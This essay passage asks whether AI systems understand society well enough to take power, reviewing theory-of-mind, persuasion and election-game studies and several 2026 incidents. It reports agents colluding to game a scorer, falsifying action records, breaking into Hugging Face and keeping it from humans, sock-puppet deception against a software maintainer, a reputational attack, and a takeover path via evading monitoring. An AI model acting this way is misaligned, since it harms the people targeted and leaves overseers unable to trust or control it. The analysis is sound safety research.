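In a larger comparison in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave a range of tests to language models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people, or better, at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 had usually drawn the right inference but tended not to commit to an answer.

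Later that year Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued that most of these tests measure the wrong thing, in a paper whose title calls theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" for language models. They distinguish literal theory of mind, predicting what someone will do, from functional theory of mind, responding sensibly to that prediction. A model that correctly predicts that its rock-paper-scissors partner will always play rock has literal theory of mind, but it has functional theory of mind only if it then plays paper. The researchers found models that predicted well but adapted badly, even when their partners behaved in very simple ways. Carlsmith's strategic awareness requires something like the functional kind, because a system has to use what it knows in its own plans.

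How a model reaches its answer is a separate question. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses theory of mind both as behaviour and as cognition, and considers how people and machines might produce similar behaviour by different methods. A different method could still work well in familiar situations, but it would be more worrying for anyone relying on the system if it failed without warning in unfamiliar ones, as it did with the transparent bag.

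More recent work tests the ability in a contest. In a 2026 simulation by Kenneth Payne, language models played the leaders of opposing countries in a nuclear crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reasoned about their opponents' beliefs and sometimes signalled one thing while doing another. The simulation comes closer to testing functional theory of mind than a story about a marble does. However, a model can write fluently about an opponent's beliefs and be wrong about them, and the opponents here were other models, not people.

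### Fourteen minutes with a stranger

Persuasion experiments measure how a conversation affects the other person, so an AI gets no credit for a fluent but mistaken theory about that person. The largest comparison with skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June and covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, supported the work, and several of the researchers are based there.

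In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI model trying to increase their agreement, and rated the statement again. The AI models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a topic unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against that group.

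Hackenburg and colleagues looked for people who might be more persuasive than the AI. They started with ordinary online workers and held a tournament among 1,154 of them to select the best. They then recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy statements themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. Forty-three of them returned for a second attempt after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. The last group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in the stronger groups could win up to £1,000.

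| Human persuaders | Number | Increase in agreement over the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Coaching narrowed the AI's lead over the debaters more than the table suggests, because the 4.6-point lead over the uncoached debaters uses the AI's average across all three experiments. When each group is compared only with the AI in its own experiment, the lead falls from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. But the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

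Averages could hide a few brilliant individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each person in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4 points below the AI's. Their main method pulls individual scores towards the group's average, which makes outliers harder to see. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

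The fourth experiment tested whether people would act on what they had heard. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

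### Why the AI was more persuasive

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why. Each claim may persuade people a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

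These explanations require very little knowledge of the other person. The AI could give 37 reasons and let the listener pick, whereas a politician who knows that a colleague cares only about her district's harbour can make a single offer. The AI's success is therefore good evidence that it can change minds, but much weaker evidence that it understands the people it persuades. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts, and they did no better than the persuaders who relied on facts. This result and the AI's success both count against the idea, common among people who doubt that AI could persuade anyone of much, that persuasion depends on warmth and personal stories.

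The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making false claims. A purchasing agent that sent the board alarming, invented figures about the cost of switching might be as persuasive as one that sent real figures, at least until someone checked them.

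Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same statements again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

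Such fading would seriously hinder someone trying to win a spring election with conversations held the previous autumn, unless they could keep the conversations going. It would matter much less to someone persuading board members on the day of a meeting. In a coup, an officer's belief about who is winning may need to last only a few hours.

The setting favoured the AI in several ways. The canvassers, who normally talk to people face to face, had to type and could not paste in prepared text. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for 15 minutes and had little to lose by changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced politicians, salespeople or negotiators might do better, and so might someone the listener already trusts.

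A board member could also stop reading the messages. Unlike the participants, she would know that they came from the software she had voted to replace, which would give her reason to be suspicious. Research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, but knowing that a message's author stands to benefit is different from knowing that the author is an AI.

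This is the clearest case here of a government institute helping to measure AI's political influence, but it measured influence over individual strangers. Influence within an organisation is different because its members talk to one another. If the purchasing agent persuades three colleagues separately by telling each a different story, one of them can warn the others, and the agent may lose the support of all three.

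### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Board games were an early way to study politics among several parties. In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Players need allies but can never fully rely on them, because no rule makes anyone keep a promise.

In 2022 researchers at Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 online games against people. It scored more than twice the players' average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once. Its planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose moves in response, and its language model wrote messages that fitted the plan.

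A 2024 study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, examined about two dozen games between people and Cicero and concluded that Cicero won through strategy and was still poor at deception and persuasion. Cicero's language model was tiny by 2026 standards, so the finding about its weakness in conversation is out of date. But the study shows how a system can win a political game without being very good at politics. A Diplomacy player who calculates moves better than everyone else can win despite negotiating a little worse. The agent at the port could not gain a majority this way, because it has no board on which to calculate moves.

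### Playing a government in a crisis

Many newer studies use general-purpose language models without a separate planner. Solopova and colleagues gave six such models the same four crisis exercises that instructors had run with groups of MBA students in the United States. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. The exercises covered tensions in the Middle East, tensions between the United States and China over Taiwan, tensions in the Arctic, and an American wildfire.

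For each country or organisation, a player chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Every exercise except the wildfire one had a second round. Solopova and colleagues counted how often each model picked the same action as the students. In the first round, agreement ranged from 54 per cent for Gemini to 25 per cent for Grok. In the second, it ranged from 33 per cent for Gemini and ChatGPT to 16 per cent for Mistral.

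The second-round figures are very low, given that choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops. A simpler explanation may be that the students saw and discussed the first-round results before choosing again, whereas the published prompt calls for both rounds' decisions in one answer. A model that followed it would have had no results to respond to. The prompt also has one model decide for all the governments, so it never faced an opponent with plans of its own.

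Solopova and colleagues found the models weakest at adversarial reasoning. The models' explanations mostly stressed stability, cooperation and avoiding escalation, and rarely justified an action as gaining an advantage over a rival. Yet every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, as the students also tended to do. A model's description of its policy as peaceful is therefore weak evidence that the policy is peaceful.

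Agreement with students does not measure skill, as Solopova and colleagues acknowledge. A brilliant strategist and a terrible one might both disagree with a class of MBA students on most questions. To tell them apart, the exercise would need to show what happened to each country afterwards.

### Electing a leader to save a lake

In other studies, agents' choices affect what they can do later. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, had groups of agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake, that grows back after each harvest. If a full lake holds 100 units and the stock doubles between harvests, eight agents can safely take 6.25 units each, or 50 in total, because the remaining 50 will grow back to 100. If each takes 12, only 4 units remain, and the simulation ends because the stock has fallen below 5.

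The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each simulation lasted at most six harvests. Some groups had no leader. In others, four candidates wrote policies before each harvest, and the agents elected one of the candidates. The researchers prompted the candidates to have different characters, from an altruist who puts the group first to a competitor who wants to do better than everyone else.

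Across all the models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 per cent more in total than leaderless groups and lasted 128.6 per cent longer. Voters mostly chose candidates who cared about the group, and the competitive candidate often got no votes. The leaderless groups did very badly. In those made up of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, the lake usually collapsed after about two harvests and never survived all six.

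Elections helped mainly by keeping out terrible leaders. In those same GPT-4o runs, groups with elected leaders harvested about 179 units on average, compared with 221 under a permanent cooperative leader and 101 under a permanent competitive one. Voters could usually recognise a bad candidate, but they were reading policies from candidates whose prompts had assigned them a character. With Gemini, a self-interested candidate sometimes did well, particularly when the prompt allowed agents to lie.

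The experiment by Faulkner and colleagues does not show that a group of AI agents can govern itself. The agents could not leave the lake, reject a result or build a following outside the group, and there were no groups of people for comparison. The researchers urge extreme caution about using such arrangements in the real world, partly because agents might collude or manipulate the process.

### Paid managers and broken deals

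*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents a harsher picture, and adds bosses, pay and private messages. In each round of its game, five agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among all five.

If all five agents contribute their 20 tokens, the pool grows from 100 to 160 and each agent gets 32, more than it started with. If one agent keeps its tokens while the other four contribute, the pool grows to only 128, and each agent's share is 25.6. The agent that kept its 20 tokens then has 45.6, while the others have only their shares.

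In many versions of the game, one agent was the manager, who could see what each agent had contributed and could spend one token to take three from an agent or give it three. In some versions, the agents elected the manager every five rounds after speeches and private offers. Seyedin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus over 20 rounds.

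The models' behaviour changed a great deal with the rules. Without a manager or any communication, Grok put something into the pool only 16 per cent of the time and Qwen never did. Once a manager could punish it, Grok always contributed. Qwen contributed more often with a manager, but still promised more than it gave. The measure of cooperation counts any contribution above zero, so Claude scored 100 per cent in the simplest version while contributing only half its tokens.

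Private deals for votes became more common when the manager's job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round. Without the salary, only Claude and Qwen offered favours in exchange for votes. With it, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did too, though much less often, and only GPT-4o never did. The salary made a five-round term worth 25 extra tokens, and the prompt told every agent to maximise its own earnings. Offering deals to get the job was therefore a reasonable way to follow the instructions, and doesn't show that the models wanted office for its own sake.

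They kept few of these deals. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from the vote to the reward, both sides honoured only 18 per cent. The voter broke 39 per cent and the manager 33 per cent. People also break political promises, but a human party boss who kept so few would soon struggle to buy votes. The game has no lasting reputations, which Seyedin and colleagues list among its limitations.

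Managers nevertheless almost always kept their jobs. In groups where all five agents ran on the same model, the first elected manager won every later election. In mixed groups, the incumbent lost only 4 of 48 elections. The voting rule explains much of this apparent skill at holding on to power. The candidate with the most votes wins, and incumbents may vote for themselves. With five voters, an incumbent with two votes wins if the other three go to three different challengers. To remove a poor manager, the agents would have had to agree on a replacement, and they hardly ever did. They failed to coordinate, much like the ten clerks at the port who all dislike a contract but never object together.

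The numbers are rough because Seyedin and colleagues ran each version only five times, did not report how much the results varied, and relied partly on a language model to decide which messages were deals or lies. They warn against reading much into differences of a few percentage points. They also did not have humans play the same game.

### A coalition agreement with invented budgets

Real coalition talks last for weeks and cover hundreds of details. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They chose this case because they could compare the result with the agreement the real parties signed.

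The researchers trained three versions of the language model Gemma 3, each on the manifesto of one of the three parties that formed the government. Another version of the largest party's model acted as the *formateur*, the politician who leads the talks and drafts the agreement. The parties negotiated for four rounds on each of 22 subjects, and the researchers ran the simulation three times.

Van Mulders and colleagues explain that training was necessary because ordinary chatbots are too neutral and agreeable to defend a party line for long. In early trials, an untrained formateur favoured the moderate parties even when the researchers told it how much power each party had. Agreeableness is a political weakness because a negotiator who gives way whenever someone objects will soon have nothing left to bargain with. The researchers could largely remove this weakness by training the models on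 modest computing equipment.

About 10 per cent of the measures in the simulated agreements fully matched a measure in the real one, and another 36 per cent matched in part. The remaining 54 per cent were absent from the real agreement. The most common problem was that the agents agreed on a plausible aim and then invented a budget, percentage or deadline that had no basis in any manifesto. One simulated agreement promised to spend 1.15 per cent of national income on education, a target the model had made up. In finance and budget policy, where most of the substance is figures, only 1 per cent of the measures had a full match.

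Even the successful matches are hard to interpret. The real parties worked from the same manifestos, so an agreement that copied some of their promises without any negotiation would also overlap with the real one. Gemma's training text may also have included the published agreement. Neither copying promises nor recalling a published agreement would help it in talks whose outcome nobody has written about yet.

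The simulation also left out the choice of partners and leader, which is often the hardest part of forming a government. The researchers fixed both in advance, so no agent had to decide whom to approach first, work out whether a rival was negotiating with someone else, or judge when to walk out. The simulation ended once the text was ready, whereas the partners in a real coalition then have to vote for one another's unpopular measures for years, despite complaints from their own members.

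### What these tests leave out

These studies test some of the skills that strategic awareness would involve, but several important ones are missing.

| What a political actor has to do | How these studies tested it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what others believe and will do | Short stories, simple games and a simulated nuclear crisis | People who hide their views for months |
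| Change someone's mind | Text conversations with paid strangers | People who know the persuader and would pay for a mistake |
| Win and keep an office | Repeated votes in groups of five to 20 agents | Human voters, rival institutions and challenges to the result |
| Make deals | Private offers over 20 rounds, and four rounds of talks between trained party models | Deals that take months to pay off |
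| Find out who really decides | Not tested, because the instructions stated everyone's role | Informal influence, such as a board member's debt to the mayor |
| Hold a coalition together | Not tested beyond a short game | Partners who face new temptations each month |
| Judge real loyalty | Not tested, because agents had no life outside the game | Whether an ally will stay when it costs her something |

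The untested skills depend most on the tacit and private knowledge that Collins thinks people get by living in a community. AI systems may still have these skills, but we can't tell whether they do from high scores on the tested ones.

Stating the rules in advance removes a large part of the problem, which is finding out what the rules are. In the game with paid managers, every agent knew there would be an election after five rounds and exactly how much a punishment cost. At the port, the purchasing agent would have to discover whether the board's members followed its written procedures.

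A different problem is that results against model opponents may not hold against people. Seyedin and colleagues told some agents that the other players were people, and this hardly changed the agents' behaviour. The researchers infer that their results may carry over to mixed teams of people and AI. But the other players were still models, and real people might have resented broken promises more, agreed on a challenger outside the game, or refused to keep playing.

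The lack of stakes could bias a test in either direction. A model may lie more readily in a token game, where lying harms nobody, than it would at work. But the people in these tests had little reason to be careful, and someone deciding what to do with a spare £1 is easier to persuade than a treasurer deciding whether to release £1 million.

The tests may also underrate current systems. GPT-4o, which appears in both election studies, dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of late 2026. A model's performance also depends heavily on the software around it, which van Duijn and colleagues call the "harness". A model that would forget a promise after a long conversation might keep it if the harness stored a list of debts and favours. None of the political games included a search for the best harness for politics.

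A better test could use Dahl's measure of power. Researchers could set up a mock port authority in which people played the staff and board for six months, with private interests and old friendships that no document mentioned. In some groups, an AI agent would try to stop the board from replacing it. In others, it would do its ordinary work and take no part in the decision. If the board kept the agent in 12 of 20 groups when it tried and in 5 of 20 when it did not, its power over the decision would be about 0.6 − 0.25, or 0.35. A human purchasing manager with the same access could try the same task in other groups, to show whether 0.35 is high.

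Such a test would be expensive. Twenty groups of ten people for each condition, including the groups with a human manager, would need 600 players, and some would drop out over six months. The players would also know that the port was not real, however well they acted. The developer would probably replace the tested model before the researchers had their results.

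## What have AI agents done to real systems and people?

Nobody has run the six-month experiment with a mock port authority, but in 2026 AI agents acted on real companies and on people who had not volunteered. These cases are useful because technical skill, organisation among agents and influence over people are separate abilities, and an agent may be strong in one and weak in another.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

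The largest case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against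 hacking switched off.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. One agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave notes in a system they all used, and asked for help. Others found the notes and replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting those flags would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI was not using.

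Collins would probably recognise this mistake. The agents knew what someone had written about the test but not how OpenAI ran it. A new employee could have learned that by asking a colleague, but the agents had only written sources and one another, and they did not correct the error in 70,000 messages.

### How the agents divided the work

One agent became the main coordinator. An earlier agent with the same task had less computing time left, so it handed its notes to the coordinator. The coordinator then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. It organised the work around three approaches: replacing the programs under attack with easier ones, altering the records of the agents' actions,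 and interfering with the scoring.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could own a resource, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It checked what the team had done in a similar case, then announced a countdown. When no one vetoed the plan, it put its copy in place. The owner thanked it after returning.

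The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove their identity. But Wijk and colleagues found one agent that seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

Ownership on the board resembles one of Searle's status functions, since an owner had only the authority the other agents gave it. The agents set up these roles without a person designing them, and often changed their behaviour to respect them. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems have no grasp of how social roles work. We can still dispute whether the agents "accepted" anything in Searle's sense, just as we can dispute whether they have beliefs.

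In Dwarkesh's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said that OpenAI had already trained its agents to work together through an approved tool. Agents had also built unapproved message boards during training, and doing so may have helped them succeed and so become a habit. She added that training could not have taught them the whole plan, because they never attacked Hugging Face in training.

It's also unclear how much the organisation achieved. The agents did some things that no single agent could have done, such as learning what happened after one of them submitted its answer and stopped running. But by 13 July they still had no general way to fool the scorer they imagined, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

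### Persuading other agents to take risks

Some experiments could help the group only if one agent risked failing its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing time left. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had already seen the flag and so had nothing to lose, while the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining time, but that going ahead was the fair thing to do. It apparently went ahead.

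The agent that had first proposed a certain kind of experiment did not give in. It withdrew when its turn came because it thought the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn. Cotra told Dwarkesh that agents would accept a loss for a large benefit to the others, but not for a small one.

This is real persuasion, but the audience was unusually easy to persuade. Most of the agents ran on the same model, had similar tasks and shared the same false belief about the scorer, so an argument that convinced the sender would probably convince the recipient too. The port's purchasing agent couldn't rely on this with a board member, whose interests and habits of thought are very different from its own.

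### Why so many joined and none reported it

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because records of earlier tests stored there might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working login details left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it gained access to data on one of the company's servers, and a second agent confirmed the result on the board. Participation among agents on the board rose quickly from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent, and about 700 took part in all.

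This looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, in which each person acts once enough others have. In his examples, people have different thresholds for how many others must act first, but copies of one model with similar tasks may have almost the same threshold, so they are likely to act all together or not at all. If one officer is ready to start a coup and the other nine each need to see one person act first, all ten join. If the nine each need to see two people act, the first officer acts alone. The agents may not have needed to watch one another, since each could have seen a promising source of information and reached the same conclusion.

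The same similarity may explain why no agent reported the others. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would be 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 6 in a million. So either each agent's chance was far below 1 per cent, or the agents' decisions were not independent. Some agents also saw no obvious way to reach a person and did not look for one.

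This weakens one argument that a takeover would be hard to carry out. The villain in The New Atlantis needs an army of human conspirators, any of whom might talk. Copies of the same model may need much less persuading and be less likely to talk. But they can't drive trucks or sign for diesel deliveries, so they would still need human accomplices who might talk.

### What the agents were after

The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several reasons.

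| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of these agents acted mainly to understand the scorer. Wijk and colleagues did not check the classifications in detail, so the exact numbers may be wrong. But no category of motive concerns control over people.

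The 66 agents' interest in equipment and login details is the best evidence here for instrumental convergence. Agents often sought such resources without a clear idea of what they would use them for. The agent that led much of the attack mainly hoped that Hugging Face's records would contain something useful to it or the other agents.

In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, so they were not acting out of ignorance of the rules. One agent refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. Another kept using stolen login details but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. These were exceptions, and agents typically noted that the attack was out of bounds, that their task was impossible and that their peers were already taking part, and then continued.

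### How much the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not question the main model or rerun the test with it because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

Wijk and colleagues had six days to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read in that time. They therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. These analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The researchers judged that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people alone could not have finished by the deadline. They noticed no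 lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an attacking agent had also falsified the record of its actions. The investigators found only small, obvious tests aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people, but they might have missed subtler ones.

Parts of the story sound like fiction, because the agents call themselves a "collective" and discuss sacrifice. Platformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that readers would have dismissed it as "too on the nose" if someone had posted it as a story. Cotra told Dwarkesh that the investigators did not know at first whether the talk of vetoes and holds had any effect or was a kind of play-acting. When they obtained a nearly complete set of transcripts, they could follow each project from one agent to the next, and saw that the messages did direct the work. Shanahan's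 account of chatbots as role players could still be right about where the behaviour came from, but the agents broke into a real company either way.

### How close was it to a takeover?

Cotra considers the incident a major warning. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her scale starts at a single agent that edits a test so that its own program passes, and it measures how ambitious, cooperative, deceptive and persistent the agents were, not how likely a takeover is.

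She thinks another increase of the same size could lead agents to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. She expects that the best agents will probably be capable of this within six months. Such a group might then interfere with the company's monitoring, bring in newer, more capable models, and gradually gain control over how the company develops AI. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models.

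The opposing interpretation is that the agents were trying to score well on a test, and that the incident shows the effects of impossible tasks and of training that makes agents too persistent. There is good evidence for this. According to Dwarkesh, Cotra herself thinks the impossibility of the tasks clearly mattered more than their involving hacking. She mentioned a biology task that lacked a tool the agent needed, and there too the agent broke out of its restrictions and cheated.

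These interpretations share most of the facts but differ over whether the motive is reassuring. The motive would be reassuring if a takeover required an AI system to want power for its own sake, but Carlsmith's argument does not depend on that. The agents at OpenAI did a great deal of unauthorised work for a goal that mattered to nobody else. But they never faced a choice where controlling people was the best way to get a higher score, and the investigation did not cover what they would have done in worse circumstances.

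METR's Frontier Risk Report found that agents overstepped their limits only to finish a task or appear to have finished it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident fit that description too, but they also handed over notes and recruited successors, so their projects could outlast the agents that began them. Agents' short working lives may therefore limit their ambition less than METR's earlier finding suggested.

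Whether the agents got halfway to a takeover depends on the measure, because they made a lot of progress in cooperation and persistence but almost none in controlling people. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at once, including all 11 of the attack's most important coordinators, probably because something external ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. One of those agents thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

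That agent would have done badly on Carlsmith's test question about being turned off. The agents often thought about automatic security checks but rarely about people who might want to stop them. They seem to have understood the computers much better than they understood the company that owned them.

### False names on a software project

The Hugging Face agents decided against at least one attempt to influence a person. An agent that had found email login details considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to some data. It first asked the other agents, and one vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), so the agent did not send it.

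Two weeks later, however, agents in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which the institute tested seven models on two hacking exercises to compare a new exercise with an existing one. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

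Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These are not rates for ordinary use, and most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It studied the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent tried to discredit Demir from a second account. The maintainer rejected the code.

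The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced part of AISI's technical write-up, which shows that the agent planned to post a comment from its second account a few minutes after its own denial, so that the comment would look independent. The agent then publicly thanked its own second account for the "independent verification".

This is a clear case of functional theory of mind, because the agent predicted what onlookers would conclude from the timing of two comments and used that prediction in its plan. But it chose the wrong project, apparently because it thought the software was connected with its exercise. Like the agents that tried to fool a check nobody was using, it made a detailed plan based on a false belief about its situation.

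AISI is not certain that the agent knew the people were real. An agent in a hacking exercise might assume that the maintainer was part of the exercise. If this agent did, the episode is weaker evidence that it is willing to deceive people, but equally strong evidence that it is able to, because the maintainer received the same messages either way.

In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made the agent think it could not succeed by permitted means. But it also behaved this way in other runs, where it had the necessary instructions. No one had told it whether or not to deceive people. Willison found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising, given the agents' internet access and the missing filters. That is a fair criticism of the test's design, but it better explains why the agents could reach people than why one of them invented witnesses.

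These agents also showed some organisation. One left public notes offering to work with others on the same exercise, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. This was a much smaller effort than the one at OpenAI, but it happened at a different institution and mostly with a different company's model.

### An attack on a volunteer's reputation

An earlier case happened outside any test. In February 2026, an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, turned it down. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

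The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes Shambaugh's summary of the incident in *Malicious AI* (2026). Shambaugh calls the post a personalised "hit piece" and believes the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code. He regards the incident as the first of its kind outside a laboratory.

A reader replied to Schneier that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. This objection is hard to answer because the AI Incident Database lists the person who deployed the agent as unknown. If that person told the agent to attack anyone who rejected its work, this is a case of human misuse, but if they told it only to get code accepted, the agent chose to attack on its own.

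Publishing the blog post required almost no technical skill and no help from other agents. The episode is relevant to power because the agent, or whoever directed it, used Shambaugh's reputation as leverage without needing access to any system he controlled. The attempt was crude, and Shambaugh responded by publishing his own account.

### What people actually did

The agents' attempts to influence people mostly failed, but some had an effect. Before the attack on Hugging Face, some agents asked for access to private datasets there, and a few received it. In the British case, a member of the public ran the malicious code, but was suspicious of it and used a secure environment built for the purpose. Neither decision gave an agent lasting power over the person who made it.

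We can learn little from one refusal about how often such attempts would work. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. If each maintainer had only a 5 per cent chance of accepting the malicious code and decided independently, an agent that tried this on 100 similar projects would have a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The maintainers might not decide independently, because the first to notice could warn the rest, as Demir did.

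Repeated attempts help an agent most when it can succeed by finding any one careless person. They help the port's purchasing agent much less, because it needs a majority of one particular board and would face the same members again at the next meeting. None of these agents tried to hold an office, keep an alliance together or make an institution depend on them.

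## Is understanding society necessary for taking control, and would it be enough?

A later agent might understand offices and alliances as well as an experienced politician does and still fail to hold an office or keep an alliance together, as experienced politicians often do. AI systems might also end up in control without any of them understanding politics that well. The claim that AI cannot take power because it does not understand society assumes that this understanding is necessary. Many predictions of takeover assume that a system clever enough to acquire it would need little else.

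### Stalin and the physicists

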